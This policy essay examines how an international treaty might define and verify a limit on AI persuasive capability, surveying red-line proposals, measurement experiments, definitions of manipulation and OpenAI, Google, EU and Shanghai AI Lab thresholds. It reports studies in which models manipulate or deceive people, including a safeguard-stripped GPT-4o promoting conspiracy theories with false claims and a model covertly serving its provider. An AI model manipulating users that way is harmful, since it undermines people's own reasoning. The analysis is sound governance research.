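# An international limit on how persuasive AI systems may be: defining and verifying a threshold

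## What a red line on persuasion would be

A red line on AI persuasion would be an agreement between states that nobody may build or run an AI system whose ability to change people's minds exceeds a stated level. In AI policy, a red line is a prohibition meant to hold regardless of the benefits of crossing it. Treaties already contain such prohibitions for chemical and biological weapons, and scientists and campaign groups have asked governments for similar prohibitions for AI. Only some of their proposals include persuasion. The worry is that one chatbot can talk privately with millions of people at once and fit its arguments to each. Whoever controls a very persuasive chatbot might shift an electorate's views without anyone outside those conversations seeing how.

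As a treaty clause, the idea might read: no party shall build or run, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to build or run, an AI system whose persuasive capability exceeds level L. Persuasive capability is how far a system can change people's beliefs or actions when someone sets it up to do so. L is a threshold, meaning a stated level of a measured quantity at which a legal consequence follows, and the consequence here is a ban. (A threshold whose crossing only sets off duties, such as reporting or extra safeguards, is a trigger. Company safety policies mostly work with triggers.)

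Most of the difficulty in the clause is in L. The parties can't apply the clause without a measure of persuasion they all accept, and they have little reason to trust it unless they can check each other's systems.

### Banning a use, limiting a capability

A ban on using AI to manipulate voters would make such a campaign illegal but not the system that ran it. A health ministry could still use the same system to persuade smokers to quit. A capability limit would make any system above the threshold illegal, even if no voter had ever interacted with it.

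A ban on manipulative uses works only if someone notices the manipulation, can distinguish it from ordinary campaigning and can trace it to whoever is responsible. By then, the election may be over. A limit on capability can apply before release, when testers can still measure how the system changes volunteers' opinions. But it also denies the system to legitimate users, such as a health ministry.

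*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a civil-society post on the OECD's AI policy website that does not speak for the OECD, divides red lines slightly differently, into limits on uses and limits on behaviours. A behavioural red line requires a system to be designed so that it never does the forbidden thing, even when a user instructs it to or tries to trick it. For persuasion, such a line is weaker than the capability limit it resembles, because of how these systems work.

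A chatbot runs on a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. People steer the model with a prompt, the text it receives before it answers. The prompt often includes standing instructions from the company that the user never sees. Post-training is further training, done after the first and most expensive round, that changes how the model behaves. It can make a model more polite or better at arguing.

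Safeguards are measures that stop a model from doing something it could otherwise do. A developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or close the accounts of people who misuse it. These measures change what the public gets but usually leave the underlying skill in the weights. A government that holds the weights can switch off the filters and try to undo the refusals with more post-training. So a model that reliably declines to write propaganda would satisfy a behavioural red line but could still break a limit on persuasive capability. The OECD-hosted post calls for designs that withstand users who try to trick the system, but an owner who retrains it is harder to defend against.

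### What the red-line proposals contain

An early list of AI red lines, drawn up by scientists, leaves out persuasion. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere. Under its five red lines, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or deceive. The line on deception forbids only a system that can consistently lead its designers or regulators to misjudge whether it might cross the other four, so it does not cover persuading a million voters. The line on power seeking comes closer to covering persuasion because it forbids actions that unduly increase the system's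 own influence, but a system that persuades people for a paying client need not gain any influence itself.

The scientists wrote several of their red lines as capability limits, in the form "no AI system should be able to". A line on persuasion could take the same form, and they called their list non-exhaustive. They would require developers to show by testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof that their systems stay inside the lines.

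Persuasion appears in the examples attached to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage and launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The call, which more than 300 prominent people have signed, names large-scale manipulation of individuals among the risks and urges governments to agree on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. It endorses no particular line, but by July 2026 the campaign's website offered examples. One, titled "Large-scale superhuman persuasion", would prohibit deploying a system that demonstrably persuades better than human experts and is used to manipulate large populations at once, for instance through influence operations aimed at elections.

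The example applies only when both conditions hold, so it leaves a good deal out. A laboratory could build a superhuman persuader and keep it on its own servers, because the example covers only deployment. A company could deploy one to sell insurance, provided the selling didn't count as manipulation. An influence operation could run a million copies of a competent system that is no more persuasive than an expert. The campaign rightly lists the example under uses, because it bans a use, though only for systems above a certain level of capability.

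The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* comes closer to a capability limit. It records a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and law, at which 76 experts from 16 countries met in London in December 2025. There was notable support, though not full consensus, for a red line that would forbid deploying systems with "superhuman persuasion" abilities that rely on behavioural targeting or psychological profiling. Under the same proposal, developers could not release a system shown to be capable of changing users' beliefs, or making users attached to it (romantically, for instance), so widely that many of them risked losing their autonomy.

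That test is based on what a system can do, so a regulator could apply it before any campaign had taken place. It still allows a developer to build and keep the system. It also gives no figure for the scale at which autonomy is threatened, which the participants recognized as a weakness. They struggled to define "material" manipulation and to see how anyone would prove that a system had caused a particular psychological harm, since effects differ between people and are often delayed. Several argued that waiting for quantifiable evidence, as companies would like, could mean that nobody ever acts. The same objection applies to a numerical treaty limit, which would have no effect until someone had produced the number.

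Others at the session suggested getting numbers from uplift studies, which compare people working alone, people working with AI help, and the AI working by itself. Participants singled out hidden loyalty, where a system covertly serves its provider instead of its user, as a distinguishing mark of unacceptable persuasion. Uplift studies would not capture this, because a system with a hidden loyalty could shift opinion by the same amount as one without.

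The OECD-hosted post offers a general method for clarifying vague red lines. Policymakers first identify what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them. The post applies this method to power seeking and leaves open whether responding persuasively to a prompt would count. It suggests that self-replication is easier to define because it consists of identifiable actions. Persuasion is harder to define because it comes in degrees, and a good answer to an ordinary question is often somewhat persuasive.

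### Where governments stand

No intergovernmental text public by early December 2026 appears to contain a persuasion threshold. The same post surveys the main instruments up to late 2025 and, on manipulation, finds only prohibited uses and general principles. The European Union's AI Act bans subliminal manipulation. The G7 countries, in their Hiroshima process, call on organisations not to develop or deploy systems that undermine democratic values. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU committed to identifying risk thresholds for the most advanced AI. The post mentions no level of persuasive capability in any of these instruments.

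The United Nations had a chance to go further at its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which drew delegations from 163 countries to Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. IISD, a sustainable-development institute, reported that Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities. Civil-society groups pressed for a red line on manipulation. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) called for prohibitions that would cover systems designed to manipulate behaviour or exploit vulnerabilities, and CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* records a request that the chairs' summary include a ban on manipulative AI design. Both requests concern a system's purpose rather than how persuasive it is.

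The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs reported emerging convergence: the promise of AI weighed against its risks, the gaps between countries in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The list does not include a red line. The next session is due in May 2027, after the Global Call's deadline.

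Since then, the UN has been divided and made little progress. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called in September for red lines with independent verification and common safety limits, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). In November, a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57 over American and European objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) describes the main points of the draft, which Russia proposed, as wider access for developing countries, respect for human rights and a warning against monopoly. These points do not include a limit on persuasion, and the draft leaves out military uses. The full Assembly was to take it up in December. CNews also reports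 that in a Security Council debate in September, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while the Chinese representative called for restrictions and close cooperation.

An agreement that omitted either the United States or China would not cover many of the strongest models, so talks between the two may matter more than the UN votes. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI safety and continue a dialogue on the technology. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two countries to set up a way to notify each other of incidents, but not comprehensive governance. One of them, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, thought they would concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental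 cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A slow change in public opinion would hardly qualify, and there might be no single event to report.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US and China also expect to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. A shared limit on persuasion would need at least that much. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent instead stressed their agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That rule covers only how AI is used, so each government makes a promise about its own conduct and keeps whatever systems it has.

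Even rules about use can take a long time to agree on. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation tells Goldberg that the UN's discussion of autonomous weapons dates back to 2013, and they discuss a recent setback in the effort to negotiate a binding treaty.

### How an experiment could supply the number

A government that wanted to propose the persuasion clause would need a value for L. The most direct way to get one is an experiment with human participants.

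Suppose researchers ask 1,000 adults to rate their agreement with a statement, such as "Our country should lower the voting age," on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each participant to one of two groups. The first group talks with an AI system prompted to argue for the statement. The second, the control group, talks with the same system for the same length of time about something unrelated, such as cooking. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. To compare the system with human experts, the researchers would add a third group that talks with a professional persuader.

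The control group is needed because people's ratings also change for reasons unrelated to the argument, such as having second thoughts or guessing what the researchers hope to see. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so these changes should be about the same in both, and subtracting the control group's change from the other group's removes them.

Take some invented results. Both groups start at an average of 50. After the conversations the first group averages 59 and the control group 51. The effect is

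(59 − 50) − (51 − 50) = 8 percentage points,

which is the average shift on the 0–100 scale relative to the control group. It does not mean that 8% of the participants changed sides. Everyone may have moved by 8 points more than they otherwise would have, or one person in five by 40 points and the rest not at all. Those are very different events in an election, and the average is the same.

A different 1,000 people would have produced a slightly different estimate, and a confidence interval shows how large that sampling uncertainty is. Suppose individual changes in each group of 500 have a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 20 points. The standard error, which measures how much the estimated effect would vary from sample to sample, is then √(20²/500 + 20²/500), or about 1.26 points. The 95% confidence interval is 8 ± 1.96 × 1.26, or about 5.5 to 10.5 points. If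 researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true average effect.

If L is 10 points, the estimate of 8 is below the limit, but the interval extends above it, so the parties could not rule out a violation. With four times as many participants, and the same averages and spread, the interval would narrow to between 6.8 and 9.2, and the system would pass. That result would apply only to the statement, participants and prompt used in the test.

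## Persuasion, manipulation and the capability for either

A test like this would show the same 8-point effect whether the system had changed people's minds with sound evidence, with invented evidence or by making them feel guilty. Most of the civil-society proposals are aimed at manipulation rather than persuasion as such, so treaty drafters have to decide which of the two to limit. They also have to decide whether the limit applies to what a system could do, how it tends to behave, how much it changes the users of a particular product, or how much it changes a whole society.

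### Kinds of influence

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion works through incentives that people can't resist, such as a threat of violence. Exploitation takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a belief or action in a way the person could, at least in theory, resist. The paper, mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, concentrates on persuasion because coercion and exploitation by AI were still largely hypothetical in 2024.

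Persuasion can be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken the person's own decision-making. Deception is manipulation that works by planting false beliefs. Manipulation can also work without deception, as when a chatbot truthfully tells a user how disappointed his mother would be, which may be exploiting his guilt. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, keeps these definitions and adds the criterion that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the person's own scrutiny.

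*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a summary of that work for the public, contrasts a model that gives someone the facts for a good healthcare decision with one that uses fear to push them into a bad decision. The contrast is easy to draw because the good method goes with the good result, which isn't always the case. A frightening advertisement may help a smoker quit, and El-Sayed and colleagues point out that sound advice about diet can lead someone into an eating disorder. They call damage done by the method "process harm", which is what a ban on manipulation targets, and damage done by the result "outcome harm".

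Philosophers have not agreed on what manipulation is. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) first describes it broadly as a means of getting people to do something they were not initially inclined to do. Good advice does that too, so a definition has to say what sets manipulation apart. Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), reviews the main attempts. Some philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason, often because the influence is hidden, but nagging and guilt trips are forms of manipulation that people notice. Others say that it is trickery, which leads people into false beliefs or unwarranted emotions, but nagging doesn't trick anyone. A third account treats it as pressure that falls short of coercion, which covers nagging but leaves out lies that involve no pressure.

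Noggle's own proposal, the Mistake Account, is that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure gets people to act against their better judgement. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition can succeed. He thinks influence can resemble clear examples of manipulation to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary.

The definition of manipulation would determine which chatbots a treaty covers. If the definition required manipulation to be hidden, a company might comply by displaying a notice that its chatbot was arguing for a client. Such a notice would not stop a companion app from sending messages that sound hurt whenever its user logs off. It seems better for a treaty to define manipulation as influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning, which covers both hidden lies and open pressure.

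That definition also doesn't require intent. Many others do. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) discusses one by Noggle, on which a manipulator intentionally influences someone's attitudes. It is unclear whether a chatbot intends anything. Software that tries out different messages and keeps whichever holds users' attention could end up using flattery and false urgency that nobody chose. The encyclopedia describes several ways to handle this, such as attributing the fault to a designer who took too little care. A treaty could avoid the problem by banning specific methods regardless of intent.

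### Four quantities

Let e(s) be the average effect that a model has on a fixed group of participants, arguing about fixed subjects, when someone runs it with setup s. The setup includes the prompt, any tools and any extra post-training. The model's persuasive capability is the largest effect that any setup can produce:

C = max e(s), taken over all setups s.

Because nobody can try every setup, the best test result is a lower bound on C (apart from sampling error), and a better prompt may later show that C is higher.

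Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or actions change after contact with the system, compared with a control group. In a given deployment, it is the effect of the operator's setup on that operator's users, and it can be well below the model's capability. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that limiting an AI system to human message lengths and typing speeds reduced its effect on political attitudes by 4.2 percentage points. Anyone with access to the underlying model could have removed those limits.

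Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative techniques under given instructions. Akbulut and colleagues measured it for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in conversations with people about public policy. They counted the share of replies that contained at least one of eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. When they told the model to use such techniques, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When they gave it a covert goal but no such instruction, and told it not to deceive, 8.8% did. A limit on propensity therefore means little unless the treaty also specifies the instructions. Nor can it replace a limit on efficacy, because the use of manipulative techniques does not consistently predict success.

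A system's total effect on a society, T, is its effect per person, e, times the number of people it reaches, n, so T = n × e. If several systems shift opinion on the same question, their totals add up, and opposite effects offset each other. T therefore depends on how many customers a company has and what its rivals are doing, so no laboratory could measure it by testing the model alone.

### Hard cases

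If a model persuades by supplying many true facts that are relevant and fairly chosen, this is rational persuasion, however effective it is. Such a model could exceed any limit on persuasive capability while having no propensity to manipulate. The case is plausible, since Hackenburg and colleagues trace the AI's advantage over expert humans to the larger quantity of information it supplied.

A model may be as persuasive with false claims as with true ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 1,092 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for the theory or against it. The chatbot was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed by post-training. Arguing for the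 theory raised average belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale between the start and end of the conversation, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. The study had no control group, because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change in one. An automated fact-checker rated over a quarter of the checkable claims for the theories as false, yet participants rated the arguments for the theories more highly than the arguments against them.

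The honest persuader and the dishonest one would score about the same on an efficacy test. Counting manipulative techniques might not distinguish them either, because simply citing an invented statistic is not one of the eight techniques that Akbulut and colleagues look for.

Checking facts would help only up to a point. In a further experiment, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Under 6% of its checkable claims for the theories were then false, but it still raised belief in them by 4.6 points, even though the theories were overwhelmingly false. Some of that effect may have come from true statements selected to mislead. El-Sayed and colleagues list such cherry-picking as a potentially manipulative mechanism of persuasion.

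Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. A limit on persuasive capability might forbid that system, even though many people would welcome the result. A limit on manipulation should allow it, but appeals to guilt are among the eight techniques, and a truthful description of a hungry child may well make a reader feel guilty. On the trickery view, whether the description is manipulative depends on whether the guilt is warranted, and software that scans transcripts is poorly suited to judging that.

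Next, take a weak persuader with an enormous audience. Suppose system A moves people by 12 points and talks to 500,000 of them, while system B moves people by 0.1 points and talks to 300 million. Their total effects are

A: 500,000 × 12 = 6 million person-points
B: 300,000,000 × 0.1 = 30 million person-points.

A capability limit of 10 points would ban A and allow B, which has five times the total effect. B's audience size is realistic, since hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots each week. B's effect would also be very hard to detect. If individual changes had the same spread as in the earlier example, an experiment would need about 307,000 people in each group for a margin of error of 0.1 points.

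The last case is a companion chatbot that nobody built to persuade. Its makers want users to enjoy the conversation and come back, so it remembers what they like, flatters them and agrees with them. El-Sayed and colleagues list flattery and agreeableness among the features that build trust and rapport, and they warn that long interactions allow persuasion in steps too small to notice. Over a year, users' views may shift a good deal. An ordinary experiment could miss this completely, because it measures average movement towards a side that the researchers chose in advance, and here there is no such side. Suppose half the users start at 30 and drift to 20, while the other half start at 70 and drift to 80. Everyone has moved by 10 points, but the average is 50 before and after, so the measured effect is zero.

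### The argument for leaving persuasion free

Cases like the fundraiser make it tempting to limit only manipulation. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Of the two forms of persuasion, only manipulation wrongs people.
2. A test can tell manipulation from rational persuasion.
3. Limiting manipulation leaves rational persuasion intact.

If all three are true, a treaty that limits manipulation gets rid of what is objectionable and costs honest persuaders nothing.

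The view that only manipulation wrongs people is close to common sense. Todd (2013) observes in *Manipulation* that manipulation seems morally problematic in ways that rational persuasion does not. One explanation is that giving someone reasons respects their capacity to decide. A sound argument can still lead to a bad result, but that doesn't mean whoever made it wronged anybody.

The premise is too narrow because it covers only the people in the conversation. If one party in an election has a far more persuasive system than its rival and uses it honestly, no voter can complain about the method, but that party may win with the weaker case because it has the better AI. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this worry about political campaigns, lobbying firms and fundraising drives. A defender of the premise can reply that money and talent already give some campaigns an advantage, and that democracies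 can deal with this through rules such as spending limits, without restricting how well anyone may argue. This reply seems right for domestic politics but is less reassuring about foreign governments, because a country can hardly enforce its election law against them.

Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong. The encyclopedia gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden. An ordinary law could make exceptions for such cases, but a red line is meant to hold whatever the benefits. Its supporters would therefore have to argue that governments can't be trusted to decide when an exception applies.

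The claim that a test can tell the two apart is weaker. El-Sayed and colleagues say that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice" because many conversations contain both, as when a fitness coach cites good evidence about exercise and also shames a client about his body. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model look for the eight techniques and compared its verdicts with human ones. On clear examples, its verdicts matched those of outside experts 94.8% of the time. On a harder set, which contained many borderline replies and no obvious negatives, they matched those of human raters only 57.3% of the time. The humans also disagreed with each other. On a small sample of the harder replies, Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce) was slightly below zero between experts and laypeople, and 0.15 between the experts and the model.

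One reply is that a treaty needs to cover only the clear cases. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who proposes a right against certain forms of manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough for law. A drafter could list a few techniques and accept that some borderline ones will escape. This would work well if models stayed as they are, but a developer who has to pass the test can train the model to avoid the listed techniques. The manipulation that remains will tend to be borderline, where the software and the human raters do worst. False claims are easier to check for than manipulation, so a rule against them might work better, though it would not catch cherry-picking.

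Costello and colleagues provide the best evidence that limiting manipulation can leave rational persuasion intact. Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds. The model remained about as good at arguing people out of them, lowering belief by 11.0 points, compared with 12.9 without the instruction. So at least for factual questions, a developer can suppress much of a model's dishonest persuasion while keeping most of the honest kind.

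The instruction is only a safeguard, however, and whoever runs the model can remove it. Costello and colleagues found that the newer GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies, but the GPT-4o without safeguards in their first experiment was about as capable of promoting them as of debunking them. A treaty that capped the capability to promote falsehoods at 5 points would have banned that model, along with its capability to correct them. Building trust and tailoring a message to its reader also help both honest and dishonest persuasion. Most people meet AI through products whose developers keep the safeguards on, so controlling behaviour would still prevent a lot of manipulation, but it wouldn't cover a government that runs its own copy of the weights.

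The argument therefore offers reasonable support for rules about how products behave, at least where the manipulation is blatant or the claims are false. Its support for a limit on capability is much weaker, because nobody has shown how to build a model that can persuade honestly but can't be made to persuade dishonestly.

### What each choice costs

Of the four limits, only a limit on persuasive capability covers everything a model could be made to do. But it doesn't distinguish fundraisers from fraudsters. A 10-point limit would ban a model that can lower belief in conspiracy theories by 12 points. It would still allow the weak persuader with 300 million users, and it might miss the companion chatbot.

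A limit on the propensity to manipulate would not restrict systems that persuade honestly. It would also cost less to check, since software can scan transcripts without measuring whether anyone changed their mind. But it would not cover a system that persuades extremely well with well-chosen facts, or prevent an owner from changing a system's instructions after the test.

A limit on efficacy in deployment would come closest to measuring what happens to users. But it would need a separate experiment for each product, audience and subject, and many of the results would arrive after the product was in use. A company might cooperate with such testing, but a state running a covert influence operation would have no reason to submit its chatbots.

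When people imagine AI deciding an election, they probably fear its total effect most. To enforce a limit on total effect, governments would have to know roughly who talks to which chatbot and how their opinions change. Many citizens would find monitoring of political conversation on that scale more alarming than the chatbots. If ten companies together exceeded the limit while each stayed well below it, the treaty would also need a rule for deciding which of them had broken it.

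## Thresholds that companies and regulators have written

Anyone drafting the persuasion clause could borrow from texts by OpenAI, Google, the European Union and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each describes a point at which influence by AI becomes too dangerous, but only one gives a number for persuasion. A treaty would need to specify what the system has to outdo, whose minds it changes, what those people then believe or do, how large the change must be, and who decides that the system has crossed the threshold.

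### A ladder of human persuaders

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was the company's first set of rules for catastrophic risks. It covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models that act on their own, and persuasion. OpenAI defined persuasive capability by the kind of human persuasion that a model could make cheap. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human work, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, whereas a model could produce anything up to its own level at almost no cost. The scale had four levels:

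- Low: the model's content is about as persuasive as a low-quality article.
- Medium: it matches typical human content, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source or a conversation with a randomly chosen person.
- High: it matches a "country-wide change agent", someone who could dramatically affect elections.
- Critical: it can get "almost anyone" to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest.

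OpenAI planned to score each model twice. For the first score, testers would turn the safeguards off and use tailored prompts and versions of the model with extra training for misuse. This score comes close to measuring persuasive capability as a treaty would define it. For the second, they would test the model with its safeguards on. OpenAI would release a model only if its second score was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that score was high or lower. The levels therefore triggered safeguards but did not limit what OpenAI could build. The company could keep and go on improving a model whose first score was critical, provided safeguards brought its second score down to high or lower. Restricting access to trusted customers could count as a safeguard.

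An internal team would run the tests and an advisory group would review them, but OpenAI's leadership would make the final decision, which the board could overrule. The company also promised audits by independent third parties. It admitted that the levels were speculative.

The framework included a sample scorecard, with placeholders instead of results, that shows how OpenAI meant to get from tests to a level. In the sample, the model's political articles changed people's beliefs significantly more than human-written ones did. Its appeals for charity raised no more money than human appeals, and it failed to write a convincing phishing email (a message that tricks people into giving away their passwords). The overall score was medium. OpenAI gave no rule for combining such mixed results, so someone who cared most about elections might have chosen a higher level.

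By April 2025, OpenAI's recent models had risen to the medium level on persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). At that level, they were about as persuasive as typical human writers, and OpenAI could still release them. The same month, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the category because persuasion did not fit the company's criteria for severe harm. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, found this argument unconvincing. OpenAI also removed the low and medium levels for every risk, saying they had played no part in its decisions.

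In May 2026, persuasion returned as "harmful manipulation", one of four risks in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules. The category covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability, with examples, for each of the other three risks, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That may be reasonable for a company that can watch its own users and close their accounts, but the four levels of 2023, though vague, were a better starting point for a treaty that has to apply before release.

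### Severe harm as the line

Google introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI abandoned its own. It is a Critical Capability Level, Google's term for a capability that could bring a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026), a model reaches the level if its manipulative capabilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes contexts as people interact with it, and if one could reasonably expect severe additional harm as a result, compared with a world without generative AI.

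Google's framework doesn't identify the high-stakes contexts or define how large a substantial change is. Google still labels the level "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially. Version 3.1 raised the recommended security for the weights of a model that reaches this level, to guard against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google advises against costlier security because it expects manipulation to cause harm relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself. Version 3.1 also introduced lower, early levels for some risks, including chemical and biological weapons, but not for manipulation.

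Like OpenAI's old levels, this one is a trigger. Google may release a model that has reached it once an internal body judges that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The safeguards are required only for release outside the company, so Google can keep such a model and continue developing it without them. Google may also consider whether a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add less danger. This makes sense for a single company, but in a treaty, one party's violation would loosen the limit for everybody else.

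Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, so that it has a warning before a model reaches them. A treaty might use a safety margin for much the same purpose. But Google may move an alert threshold if a model reaches it and the company concludes that the critical level is still distant, whereas a party to a treaty could hardly be free to move the safety margin in this way.

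When Google introduced the level, a representative said the company had developed new tests that include human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Experiments like those of Akbulut and colleagues can measure how far participants' beliefs move, but not whether the same movement outside the laboratory would cause severe harm, which the wording also requires. Google makes that judgement itself. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes much of the update but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

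The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, also starts from harm. It covers manipulation, defined as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, among large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The Code sets no level of its own and leaves developers to define tiers of risk. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a template for companies based mainly on the Code's safety chapter, which includes a section for estimated timelines to higher tiers. OpenAI could not fill in that section for manipulation because it has no manipulation tiers.

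Article 5 of the AI Act, which is binding law, bans the sale, supply or use of an AI system that works by subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three conditions hold. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision. They must lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Another clause bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or their social or economic situation.

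The ban applies if a system has either the aim or the effect of distorting people's behaviour, so it can cover a system whose makers never intended that. Article 5 sets no limit on how persuasive a system may be, so it would allow an extremely persuasive system that relied on honest argument. It could still prohibit a weakly persuasive system that tricked a few people into ruinous loans.

### A success rate

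The only numerical threshold comes from China. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published a framework in 2025 that divides AI risks into green, yellow and red zones. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine release with monitoring. One that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, its developer should suspend development, deployment or both until the risks have been adequately reduced. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) applied the framework to 18 models from Chinese, American and French companies.

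For persuasion, the laboratory set the yellow line at a 60% success rate, counting an attempt as successful if the dialogue significantly shifted opinion. Most of the 18 models fell in the yellow zone. The laboratory reported that no model had crossed a red line, but its method could not test the red line for persuasion.

The difficulty comes partly from how the framework defines its lines. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line marks a concrete scenario that could contribute to one. Both take into account where people would use the model, who might misuse it and what it can do. A persuasion experiment measures only what the model can do, not whether a foreign intelligence service will obtain it or whether a country's media will expose the resulting campaign.

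In a newer version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, published in February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues tested how well ten recently released models persuade other models. They found that current reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were significantly better at persuasion than earlier generations. They also proposed a training method that reduced shifts in opinion by up to 62.36% without harming general abilities. They describe the method as a remedy for "persuasion vulnerabilities", so it seems to make models harder to persuade. If so, it would not help bring an overly persuasive model back under a legal limit.

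Using models as the audience would let treaty inspectors run thousands of test conversations overnight without recruiting volunteers. But the treaty is meant to protect people, and a model that is good at changing another model's answer may not be equally good at changing a voter's mind. The parties would first need evidence that tests on models rank systems in the same order as tests on people.

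### The texts side by side

| Text | Comparison used | People affected | Outcome | Number for persuasion | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023, "high" | A "country-wide change agent" | Not stated | Changed beliefs or actions | None | OpenAI's leadership; the board could overrule it |
| OpenAI, 2023, "critical" | None | "Almost anyone" | Action against one's natural interest | None | The same |
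| OpenAI, 2026 | None | The public, including voters | Distorted behaviour, such as through election interference | None | OpenAI |
| Google, version 3.1 | A world without generative AI | People in unnamed high-stakes contexts | Changed beliefs and behaviour, with severe harm | None | Google's internal governance bodies |
| EU Code of Practice | None | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Distorted behaviour or beliefs | None | The developer, under EU supervision |
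| AI Act, Article 5 | What the person would otherwise have decided | Any person or group | A decision that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm | None | National authorities and courts |
| Shanghai AI Lab, yellow line | The target's earlier opinion | People or other AI models | A significant shift in opinion | 60% success rate | The laboratory, for its own report |

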